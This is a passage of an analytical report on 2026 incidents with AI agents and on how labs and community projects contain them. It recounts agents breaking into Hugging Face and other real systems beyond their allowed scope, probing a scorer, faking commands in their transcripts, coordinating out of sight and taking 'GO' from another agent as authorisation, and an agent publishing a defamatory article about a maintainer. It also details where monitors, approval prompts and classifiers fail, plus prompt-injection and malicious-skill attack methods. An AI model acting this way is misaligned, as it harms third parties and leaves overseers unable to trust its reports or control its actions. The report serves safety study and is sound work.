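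OpenAI also had safeguards that it deliberately left off in this evaluation, as it explained on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran them with ChatGPT's ordinary harness and instructions. OpenAI's post about long-running models and the new monitoring system is dated 20 July, the day the company traced the intrusion to its own agents.

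### What the investigators found

In two August documents, OpenAI identifies four patterns in its models' behaviour: cheating, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. ExploitGym contains 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that had more time to reason were more likely to join the discussion. OpenAI has since isolated its research systems more strictly, begun monitoring its models' reasoning in far more of its training and evaluation, and started rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

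OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors specifically to detect the behaviour in this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how they will perform next time.

OpenAI also invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate, and they spent six days at its offices. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report. They estimated from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and that 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

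The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce correct answers, but they believed a second check, which OpenAI had not implemented, would reveal how they had obtained them. If the investigators are right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have prevented the attack.

They also found that some agents had learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts they examined contained at least one such substitution, and all the substitutions were small in scale. OpenAI reports that the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its monitors read. Even so, a lab that relies on its own records has reason to keep a copy that agents cannot reach.

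METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine and could remove confidential information. The investigators wrote that, except where they said so, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their estimates are approximate because they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. A more important limit is that METR was not asked to cover OpenAI's response, so the account of what the company knew in May and June comes entirely from OpenAI.

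### What other labs found when they looked

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records, and it reported the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in six of 141,006 evaluation runs. Four of the six involved the same target, so Anthropic counted three incidents. An outside company had built the exercises and, through a misunderstanding, left them connected to the internet, while Claude was told in its instructions that it had no connection.

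The failure occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A failure this rare is hard to find by reading a sample, but Anthropic had complete records and identified all three incidents within two days of starting to look. The earliest dated from April. Before that search, the share of failures reported (*r*, as defined for community reports) was zero.

The first search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found later while collecting transcripts for METR to examine. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, but found no further cases of similar severity.

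Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed that everything it attacked was part of a simulation. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted signs of the real internet in ways that let them continue. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems ran. When Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, the model usually still went ahead, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Newer monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed this case because they accepted the reasoning that nothing was real, which is a reason to be less confident in similar monitors than OpenAI is.

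Anthropic did not regard the incidents as a new kind of misalignment because it had described milder forms of the same behaviour before. But it had not anticipated them in its pre-release tests. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted area.

Other reports followed on 4 August, when two outside testers described cases in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's most advanced models had tried to break into other organisations' systems, sometimes successfully. One of the testers, the UK AI Security Institute, had documented 19 actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also listed Meta among the organisations that had disclosed such incidents. The Decoder reported that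 METR had documented dozens more across the major companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*. METR wanted companies to log every incident and investigate the causes of the most serious ones.

Even a large community of hobbyists would have had almost no chance of discovering the Hugging Face failure first, because it would have had to reproduce OpenAI's setup. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, disabled safeguards that its customers cannot disable, and let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. The main model was not available to anyone else.

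### Who told the public

The labs' better access to these failures would matter less if they always published what they found. In Anthropic's case, the public depended entirely on the company to disclose the failures, because neither of the first two affected organisations it reached had noticed anything.

Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion, detected and contained it, then announced it on 16 July. The model was "still not known" at that point, according to the disclosure, which Willison quotes. OpenAI named the model five days later. It might have disclosed the incident anyway, but Hugging Face had already published its account by the time OpenAI understood its own role.

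Outsiders, rather than the lab or a corporate victim, brought a third incident to light. For roughly two months, OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages on DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki. Fortune (2026) credited the discovery to independent researchers who call themselves the Nightingale collective and who documented more than 15,000 edits going back to mid-May. OpenAI had already known about the episode for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The company replied that it had not announced this incident because it resembled those it had already shared, and acknowledged that it needed standards for when to disclose.

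Volunteers then searched for other places where the agents had gathered, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that they kept finding more. These volunteers could contribute without running an agent because the agents had left traces on public websites. Outsiders can't find misbehavior this way if it happens only on a lab's own servers.

As with Heartbleed, the public dates are misleading about who knew first. The Nightingale researchers' work gave the public new information, but the lab already knew about the incident and had decided not to announce it.

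### Whether the labs used public experience with groups of agents

Some experience with agents that influence one another was already public by July 2026, including Moltbook and the February experiment by Shapira and colleagues, in which the agent Ash accepted approval from someone who was not its owner. Something similar happened during the attack on Hugging Face. One agent hesitated over whether it had permission, another posted "GO", and the first treated this as authorisation and continued.

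OpenAI is now building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. One would expect this if it had absorbed the earlier lesson, but no source shows that it did. In its summary of the incident, OpenAI attributes the communication between agents to its own training, which had taught models to work together, and does not mention Moltbook or any other public experiment. It could have learned from one without citing it, but the same weakness had just contributed to a break-in at another company, so OpenAI did not need an outside report to notice it.

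The February experiment might still have given OpenAI an earlier reason to test whether agents would take orders from one another. But it used different models, and its agents were personal assistants, so OpenAI's researchers could reasonably have thought it barely relevant to a cybersecurity evaluation. They had much more relevant evidence from late May, when their own colleagues saw an agent using the message board, and the evaluations still continued. A report about somebody else's agents is unlikely to have had more effect.

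## Who had the containment techniques first

Developers now contain agents mainly with operating-system sandboxes, command rules, human approval, automated review of risky actions, and control of outgoing network traffic.

In May, OpenAI (2026) explained in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* how it uses all five on its own employees' agents. Suppose an engineer asks Codex to fix a bug. The sandbox lets Codex edit the project's files and run tests without asking. A command rule lets it read a related discussion on GitHub. A second model reviews requests to act outside the sandbox, such as changing a file elsewhere on the machine, and refers the riskier ones to the engineer. Codex can contact the websites OpenAI expects it to need, must get approval for unfamiliar ones and cannot reach those on a blocked list. Administrators can prevent engineers from overriding these limits.

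### Operating-system sandboxes

Before a command starts, the harness gives the operating system a policy specifying which files the command may read or change and whether it may use the network. The operating system blocks anything the policy does not allow. This cannot prevent harm from permitted actions, so an agent that may edit a folder can still ruin everything in it.

Codex's sandbox is a well-documented case of a lab learning from an older open-source project. Its developers built it largely from existing parts. Matin (2025), an OpenAI engineer, explained in a June talk, *Safety and security for code-executing agents*, that the command-line version of Codex used Seatbelt on Apple computers and two kernel features, seccomp and Landlock, on Linux. Apple has included Seatbelt in its operating system since the 2007 version, Leopard, but documentation was hard to find, so Matin's team drew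 heavily on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, which uses Seatbelt to restrict its own processes.

Anthropic followed in the autumn, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code* (2025) reported in November. It used Seatbelt too, with an open-source tool called bubblewrap on Linux, and published its own code. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* later reported that the standard components, which had already survived years of attacks, held up in all the company's products, while the software its engineers had written around them had flaws.

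OpenClaw had a sandbox by early January 2026. The release notes for OpenClaw's *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026) describe adjustments to it, so the first version must be older, but the project itself began five months after Matin's talk. The sandbox uses Docker, a widely used program for running software in containers. Both sides had already isolated code this way or similarly. In 2023, OpenAI ran Python code written by ChatGPT in an isolated environment on its own servers, and Auto-GPT could run Python files in a Docker container.

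### Command rules

A command rule checks the text of a proposed command against a list to determine whether to run it, refuse it or ask for approval. System administrators have used similar lists since about 1980, when the first version of sudo, a Unix program, let them specify which privileged commands a user could run. Such rules are predictable and take little computation. By the time of Matin's talk, Codex could use the network only through commands approved for that purpose. OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, had lists of permitted commands for each agent by 18 January 2026, according to its changelog (Clawdbot, 2026).

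OpenClaw's maintainers learned from the 77 advisories about their command checker that a command's text does not reliably show its effects. According to a security roadmap OpenClaw published in spring 2026, the checker now looks for commands nested inside other commands and rejects some forms it cannot interpret. But even if it interpreted every command correctly, a fixed list could not distinguish deleting a folder the user wanted gone from deleting one by disastrous mistake.

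The maintainers also turned past flaws into 148 search patterns, which they run on every proposed change to OpenClaw's code. Each pattern comes from an advisory, a report or a code review. The patterns are easier to reuse than advisories, which usually describe one mistake at a time. A company whose agent started from a copy of OpenClaw could run the patterns on its own code.

### Human approval and the habit of saying yes

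A harness that requires human approval shows the user a proposed action and waits. In OpenClaw, the user can allow the command once, always allow it, or deny it. If the agent changes a command after the user has approved it, OpenClaw may reject the altered version.

Auto-GPT, a community project, asked users to approve each step before Codex or Claude Code did. It had this feature in spring 2023, nearly two years before Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025. At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed permission to change them, run commands or use the network. There is no evidence that Anthropic took the idea from Auto-GPT, and it had little need to, because command-line programs had been asking people to confirm deletions for decades.

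Approval prompts work only if people read them. Users who face constant requests tend to approve them by habit or switch them off, a problem called approval fatigue. Matin said in June 2025 that nobody wants to sit and keep clicking "approve". The problem appeared at Anthropic within weeks of Claude Code's launch, and users were accepting about 93% of requests. The sandbox let Claude do more without asking, which reduced prompts by 84%.

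The problem persisted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, put the approval rate at 97%. That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, since a careful person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests that they exercise judgement when a decision seems worth their time. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told Claude to stop asking about a type of shell command.

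Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. It replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers, who did not know that the study was about approvals, refused the command 143 times (13.6%). The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

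Anthropic sells the product that did best in this comparison. The testers also were not protecting their own projects, and people would probably be more careful with code they cared about. But the stakes were low for all the testers, so that does not explain why those who had seen many prompts did so much worse. The experiment is good evidence of fatigue, but weaker evidence of how much danger real users miss.

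Approval also fails when someone has deceived the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded a colleague to give Claude Code instructions that looked routine but included a step that sent login credentials to an outside address. Claude carried out that step in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would have been reliable.

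### Automated review

In auto mode, which Anthropic announced on 24 March 2026, another model takes over most of the user's decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works:

1. Claude can read files and edit those in the project folder without review, because the user can inspect and undo the edits.
2. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow them. It sees the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision, or the material Claude has read, which might contain an injection.
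3. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking. If it objects, a slower check reasons about the action.
4. If the slower check objects too, Claude receives the refusal and looks for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

The first check alone stopped 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's employees. Adding the second reduced this to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through. Together, the two checks missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, when someone asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier treated the request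 as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic describes auto mode as a big improvement for people who have switched approvals off and arguably a step backwards for people who read every request carefully. Judging by its August figures, few people seem to read every request carefully. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August.

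OpenAI had similar features. By June 2025, its web-browsing agent Operator had a monitor that checked for potentially sensitive actions, and by May 2026 Codex could have a model review requests to leave the sandbox. Older security software has no close equivalent. Intrusion detection systems recognise known patterns of attack, but they don't check whether an action matches what the user asked for.

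OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* announced an optional auto mode in early June 2026, about ten weeks after Anthropic's announcement. ("YOLO", short for "you only live once", is the project's name for running commands without approval.) The post says that OpenAI already used the same pattern in Codex, which is strong evidence that the technique moved from a lab to a community project.

The two versions differ. OpenClaw runs any command that matches its list of permitted commands and sends the rest to a reviewing model, which may allow a single low-risk command or refer the decision to the user. The post lists the command and the folder it would run in among the information the reviewer receives, but it does not list the user's messages. If the reviewer never sees them, it can judge whether a command looks risky but not whether the user wanted it. According to the project's roadmap, whether the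 user wanted it is the question users care about.

### Whether users' workarounds prompted the change

Anthropic clearly designed auto mode in response to how users were handling permission requests. Claude Code had a setting that disabled all of these requests, and people used it even though its name included "dangerously". Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presented auto mode as a safer alternative to that setting. In *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, the blogger thezvi called auto mode "famously requested" and wrote that many people had previously clicked "yes" mostly without thinking.

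This passes most of the tests for absorption. Users showed that the existing protection did not work, Anthropic cited their behaviour, and the product changed. But they were Anthropic's own customers, and the company learned much of this from its usage data. Its log of incidents from employees' use of Claude, including deleted code branches and attempted changes to a live database, also supplied examples of what to block. None of this required a community project. According to OpenClaw's roadmap, its users had the same habit and switched prompts off after a few minutes, but the roadmap appeared after auto mode had launched.

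### Control of outgoing traffic

An agent that has read something confidential can do much less damage if it cannot send that information anywhere. The usual method is to route the agent's traffic through a proxy, a program that checks the destination of each request and then forwards or blocks it. Squid, an open-source proxy that can do this, dates from 1996. On 3 June 2025, OpenAI let users of the cloud version of Codex choose which websites the agent could reach. Claude Code's sandbox, released that autumn, denied network access by default.

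OpenClaw's Docker sandbox has no network connection, but this helps only users who turn the sandbox on. For everyone else, the maintainers first had the program check web addresses before fetching them. They found this insufficient and built Proxyline, which sends OpenClaw's ordinary traffic through a proxy that the user chooses and that does the blocking. Proxyline was available by the time of the spring roadmap, and in August 2026 OpenClaw added an optional list of permitted destinations. Neither covers every kind of connection that a program outside the sandbox could make, as the maintainers acknowledge in the project's documentation.

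OpenClaw can also keep protected passwords out of the model's context. The model works with a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real password as the request leaves. The maintainers chose this design assuming that traffic controls will sometimes fail, and that the agent could then leak only the placeholder. Anthropic takes a related precaution in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, by keeping credentials outside the virtual machine where Claude's code runs.

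An agent can leak data through a destination it is allowed to contact. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to function, and an outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to someone else's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because they were going to an approved address. Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the session's own credentials. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, the company had also received reports of three flaws that let code run before a Claude Code user had agreed to trust a folder, and it fixed them. In these cases Anthropic did learn about containment from outsiders, but those outsiders found the flaws by examining its products.

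### OpenClaw's defaults

OpenClaw loosened approvals around the time Anthropic was automating them. An early code change, *fix: default exec security to allowlist*, let commands on a permitted list run outside the sandbox, and by default OpenClaw asked the user about the rest. In early April 2026, about ten days after Anthropic announced auto mode, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that by default ran commands outside the sandbox without asking. The release notes don't include a reason. Shapira and colleagues ran their experiment in February, before that release, so their agents may have differed more from a default installation than OpenClaw's later documentation suggests.

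Sandboxing and command approval were still off by default in August because, as Steinberger explained, OpenClaw serves one trusted person. OpenClaw's documentation describes stronger protection as something users configure deliberately. In its June post, the project had also said it wanted to protect people "without taking away operator choice".

This reasoning is sound for the operator, who can already run any command on their own computer. But a trustworthy user still receives email from strangers, which may contain prompt injections, and the model may misunderstand an honest request. The choice is easier to defend for a developer who has read the documentation than for someone who installed the program because a friend recommended it.

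### Protection supplied by companies

OpenClaw's popularity gave other companies a reason to improve its security. The chip maker NVIDIA makes OpenShell, a sandbox that OpenClaw users can choose instead of Docker. OpenClaw copies the agent's workspace into a separate environment and runs commands there. OpenShell restricts those commands at the kernel level and blocks network connections that are not on a permitted list. NVIDIA also distributes NemoClaw, a version of OpenClaw that includes this protection.

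In OpenShell's default mode, OpenClaw copies the workspace back to the user's machine after each command, so a mistaken deletion in the copy can reach the original files. Users also have to choose OpenShell or install NemoClaw, and those who do probably already worry about security.

### Small projects with stricter defaults

Some smaller projects put containment first. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists 30 agents similar to OpenClaw, and the descriptions of seven mention isolation, security or safety. NanoClaw runs its assistant in a container, Autobot uses restrictions in the operating system's kernel, and ZeptoClaw combines isolation with a scanner for exposed passwords. ZeroClaw's README describes a default mode in which the agent needs approval for medium-risk actions and cannot carry out high-risk ones.

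Li and colleagues describe these projects briefly, without release dates, and did not test whether the protections work. Most of the projects seem to have followed OpenClaw, which would put them well after Codex's sandbox. Still, they did more than reveal problems for others to solve, because their developers made choices that OpenClaw's developers had declined to make. Most users never change default settings, so a project that turns on an old technique by default may prevent more harm than one that invents a better technique but leaves it off.

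On 16 February 2026, Docker (2026) published instructions for running NanoClaw inside one of its sandboxes, and it later announced a partnership with the project. In both this case and NVIDIA's work on OpenClaw, a community project attracted users and a company supplied the isolation.

### The dates side by side

Labs, vendors and older open-source projects generally supplied the containment techniques, apart from Auto-GPT's early use of approvals and the stricter defaults of some small projects. Community projects had a less clear role in showing what protection people need, because Anthropic had already learned from Claude Code's users, months before OpenClaw existed, that constant approvals were failing. OpenClaw's clearest contribution to containment was to create enough demand for a secure personal agent that companies such as NVIDIA began to supply the parts.

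The table gives the earliest documented examples among the products discussed here. "By" means that the feature may be older.

| Technique | Older software | Lab product | Community project | Direction of travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Seatbelt, 2007 | ChatGPT, 2023, on OpenAI's servers; Codex, by June 2025, on users' computers | Auto-GPT, 2023, for Python files; OpenClaw, by January 2026 | From older software to both |
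| Command rules | sudo, about 1980 | Codex, by June 2025 | OpenClaw, by January 2026 | From older software to both |
| Human approval | Command-line programs, decades ago | Claude Code, February 2025 | Auto-GPT, spring 2023 | Community project earlier, but no known link to the labs |
| Automated review | No close equivalent | Operator, by June 2025; Claude Code, March 2026 | OpenClaw, June 2026 | From a lab to OpenClaw |
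| Control of outgoing traffic | Squid, 1996 | Codex, June 2025 | OpenClaw, by spring 2026 | From older software to both, with the lab earlier |

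## Who bears the harm

A sandbox mainly protects the computer it runs on. It gives much less protection to people who write to the agent's owner, maintain software that the agent wants to change, or run servers that can be accessed with a key stored on that computer. Losses to people who did not choose to run the agent are called externalized harm. People who build their own artificial pancreas cause very little externalized harm.

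An exposed OpenClaw control panel can harm both its owner and the people the owner communicates with. The owner may lose passwords and keys. Jamieson O'Reilly warned in a post on X, quoted by Krebs on Security, that an intruder could also read months of private messages and attachments from every connected app, and write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name.

When employees install agents without permission, they get the convenience, but their employer bears most of the loss if an intruder reaches the company's files. CSO Online's *OpenClaw integrates VirusTotal malware scanning as security firms flag enterprise risks* (2026) reported that security researchers had found such installations to be widespread.

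Some people have had OpenClaw installed on their machines without their consent. On 28 January 2026, an attacker opened a GitHub issue for Cline, an AI coding assistant, and hid an instruction in the title. Cline's developers used a Claude agent to sort issues, and the hidden instruction gave the attacker initial access. The attacker then exploited several more flaws to add a package to an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw with full access on thousands of systems. The flaws were in Cline's process, and OpenClaw was just the software the attacker chose to install, so the incident provides little evidence about OpenClaw's security.

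### Malicious skills on ClawHub

In January 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy CERT, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 more, 354 of them from a single account.

The security company Koi disclosed the campaign the next day. Its researcher Oren Yomtov had audited all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace with help from his own OpenClaw agent. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) attributed 335 of the 341 malicious skills to one campaign.

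A typical skill in this campaign offered to summarise YouTube videos or track a cryptocurrency wallet. Its documentation looked professional, but a "prerequisites" section told the user to install a helper program first. On Windows, this was a trojan in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners could not open. On a Mac, the user had to paste a command that fetched a second set of commands, which then fetched the malware. Antiy suggests technically skilled people were easy targets because they are used to installing extra components to make AI tools work.

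The Mac malware was Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, documents, Telegram chats, more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, and SSH keys, which are used to log in to other computers. The user bears the loss of the wallets, but the chats contain other people's messages, and an SSH key may give access to an employer's servers.

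The six skills outside the main campaign used other methods. A fake weather tool sent the attacker the file where OpenClaw kept its keys for paid AI services. Two skills for betting on prediction markets worked as described but also gave an attacker control of the computer when the user ran a search.

It is unclear how many people lost anything. Sixty malicious skills from one account were still available on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads in total. A download could infect someone only if the user or the agent then followed the instructions, and some of the downloads may have come from automated programs.

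### Why the counts differ

By 16 February, Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824, but the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%. Antiy had already reported 1,184 on 5 February, but it counted every malicious package in ClawHub's history, including those the maintainers had removed. Two accounts had published 90% of these packages, so banning one account could reduce the number listed by hundreds. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reported more than 230, but only for discoveries up to 1 February.

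Later studies used different standards of proof. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) examined 66,157 skills collected on 20 April, selected 2,473 candidates, and confirmed 627 as malicious by running them and reviewing the evidence by hand. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in the marketplace's records. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76, because the researchers did not have time to review everything their tools had flagged and counted each skill once, however many versions it had.

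A scanner flag is much weaker evidence than a confirmed case. *Context Matters* (2026) reported in March that ClawHub's two scanners had flagged 36% and 42% of the skills they checked, and suggested that many of these were harmless. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found that in June, ClawHub classed 25,504 of 67,453 skills as suspicious but only 206 as malicious. The apparent share of bad skills on ClawHub therefore ranges from 0.3% to 42% in figures published within about four months.

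| Source | Date in 2026 | Malicious skills | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 341 of 2,857 | All skills then on the marketplace |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | 1,184 | All packages ever published, including removed ones |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 of more than 10,700 | Koi's total as the marketplace grew |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 20 April | 627 of 66,157 | Cases confirmed by hand after automated screening |
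| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | May | 76 | Cases confirmed by hand, with many flags unreviewed |
| *ClawHub Security Signals* | June | 206 of 67,453 | ClawHub's own verdict |

### Scanning begins

OpenClaw's maintainers had removed many of the skills by 3 February. They also let users report skills, and a skill was hidden automatically once three different users had reported it. By 9 February, eight days after Koi's disclosure, they had arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, to check every new skill. OpenClaw said it automatically approved skills that the service rated benign, left suspicious ones available with a warning, and blocked malicious ones. The service also rescanned every active skill daily. In its announcement, OpenClaw warned that this was "not a silver bullet", since a skill can misdirect an agent in plain English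 without containing any malware.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the marketplace from February to May and found five malicious skills that scanning had not blocked. Two of them, published on 17 May, used the same kind of fake prerequisite as the January campaign. A third had 22 megabytes of filler in one file, which can make a scanner skip the file as too large. Another security company had publicly described that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

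The remaining two skills were financial schemes. One was presented as an adviser on banks and brokers, and made the agent recommend products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency for the launch of a new token, which its operator bought first at the lowest price. Outside buyers, even those who had never heard of OpenClaw, could have mistaken the agents' activity for real demand and paid too much. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

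### What the boom left behind

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, measured how the ClawHub marketplace coped with growing from 33,399 skills in March to 65,175 in June, a period of 91 days. In June, 78% of the skills had no stars or comments to suggest that anyone had examined them.

Of the skills whose text the researchers could read, 85% contained signs that the agent would use some privileged capability, most often running commands (58%) or using the network (57%). Even a harmless weather skill needs the network, so the 85% figure shows how much there is to review but not how much is dangerous. Skills with no feedback were no more likely than others to show these signs.

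ClawHub ran three scanners on almost every skill. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three assessed. To find out which scanner was right, two people with software security experience labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They flagged any skill with a definite concern that a person should review, a wider category than malware.

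A scanner based on a language model caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers flagged. VirusTotal caught 25%, and a program that searches the files for suspicious patterns caught 22%. The reviewers would have flagged 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These rates apply only to a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, and the rates for the whole marketplace may be quite different. VirusTotal does better on conventional malware. It had flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub classed as malicious in *ClawHub Security Signals*.

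Xiong and Zhang also tested whether simple facts about a skill, such as its downloads or number of versions, predicted whether it would still be listed in July, but none did so reliably. They describe the rapid growth as a burden on review, "not demonstrated insecurity". That seems right, because the studies that confirmed cases by hand found a small minority of skills to be malicious.

ClawHub became less open during the study. The public archive of its skill files became inaccessible and the site stopped displaying comments, which left outsiders with fewer records to learn from.

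### Exposed installations

Other researchers counted OpenClaw control panels that anyone could reach over the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reported 21,639 on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Bitsight's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reported more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February, which can include installations that were online only briefly. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reported 63,070 on 31 March and described this as a sharp fall from a February peak.

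Exposure means only that a control panel responded to a scanner. Most of the panels Censys found required a token, which works like a password, so far fewer would have let a stranger in, and intruders may have broken into even fewer. Panels that require a token are still at some risk, because a flaw in the login code could let intruders into thousands of them at once.

The counts also leave out many people at risk. Censys searched for pages with either of the project's two earlier names in the title, so it would have missed pages that already used the new name. An agent that scanners can't detect may also still install a malicious skill or follow instructions hidden in an email.

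### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, had never used the agent that attacked him. In February 2026 the agent, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun, submitted a small change to make matplotlib faster. Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires every contribution to involve a person who understands it. He had also reserved the task for new programmers, and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to do it.

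The agent looked up Shambaugh's past work and personal information before it wrote its article. In the article, it accused him of prejudice, speculated that he felt threatened by AI, and presented invented details as facts. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he could handle a blog post but worried about what a similar attack would do to someone with a secret. He also wondered whether an employer's AI would find the article and treat it as true.

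About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, generally where people had linked to its article instead of his account. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations attributed to him that he had never written, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. He had to correct two sets of false statements that he had done nothing to cause.

The agent's owner came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The owner had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the owner's data but not Shambaugh. When the agent asked questions, the owner usually told it to respond without asking. After the article drew criticism, the owner told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six days. The owner had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company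 could see everything the agent was doing.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that its owner had ordered or approved the article, and a 5% chance that a person had written it. The agent had been active for 59 hours without a break and had produced long, researched posts faster than a person could. But no one can verify the owner's account, and only the agent's public activity is on record. If the owner ordered the attack, the harm to Shambaugh was the same, but the case is an example of misuse and provides little evidence about how agents behave when left alone.

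### When lessons are worth the harm

People will generally run an agent if they expect to gain more than they lose:

private benefit > private loss

Society also has to count harm to others and anything useful that people learn:

social value = private benefit − private loss − harm to others + value of lessons

It is easy to overestimate the value of lessons. If a community project discovers a failure in January and a lab would have discovered it in July, the project deserves credit for at most six months of avoided harm. After July, everyone would have had the lesson anyway. For a single lesson:

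value of lesson = harm avoided per month × months by which protection arrives sooner

A lesson the lab already knew has no value by this measure. Publishing a failure can also help attackers before it helps anyone else, as the announcement of Heartbleed did.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten thousand people run a permissive agent for a year. Each gains $300 in convenience, loses an average of $100 through the agent's mistakes, and causes $260 of harm to other people. The users gain $2 million in total and everyone else loses $2.6 million, so society loses $600,000 before counting the value of any lessons. Suppose the users also discover one failure, and that a lab's protection against it would save the lab's customers $200,000 a month.

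| Months by which protection arrives sooner | Value of the lesson | Social value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | −$600,000 |
| 3 | $600,000 | $0 |
| 6 | $1.2 million | +$600,000 |
| 12 | $2.4 million | +$1.8 million |

Society goes from a net loss to a net gain when protection arrives three months sooner, but a slow response from the lab can turn the gain back into a loss. If the lab would have protected its customers after six months anyway, and takes four months to act on the community's report, protection arrives only two months sooner and society is $200,000 worse off. Users make the same decision in every row because each expects to gain $200.

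No one has reliable figures for these quantities, but the cases above suggest how much new information some harms produced. The main lesson of the ClawHub campaign was already known. Koi had tracked the same kind of attack on code libraries and browser extensions, and Antiy complained that each new type of marketplace repeats the security mistakes of earlier ones. The two financial schemes Unit 42 reported were more informative because they depended on agents making recommendations and spending money. The attack on Shambaugh was also informative. Anthropic had previously seen models attempt blackmail in tests, but it had called those scenarios contrived, whereas Rathbun's instructions were quite ordinary.

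Even when social value is positive, the people harmed may get nothing. In the last two rows of the table, the lab's customers benefit while strangers who never agreed to take part are harmed.

### Restricting permissive agents

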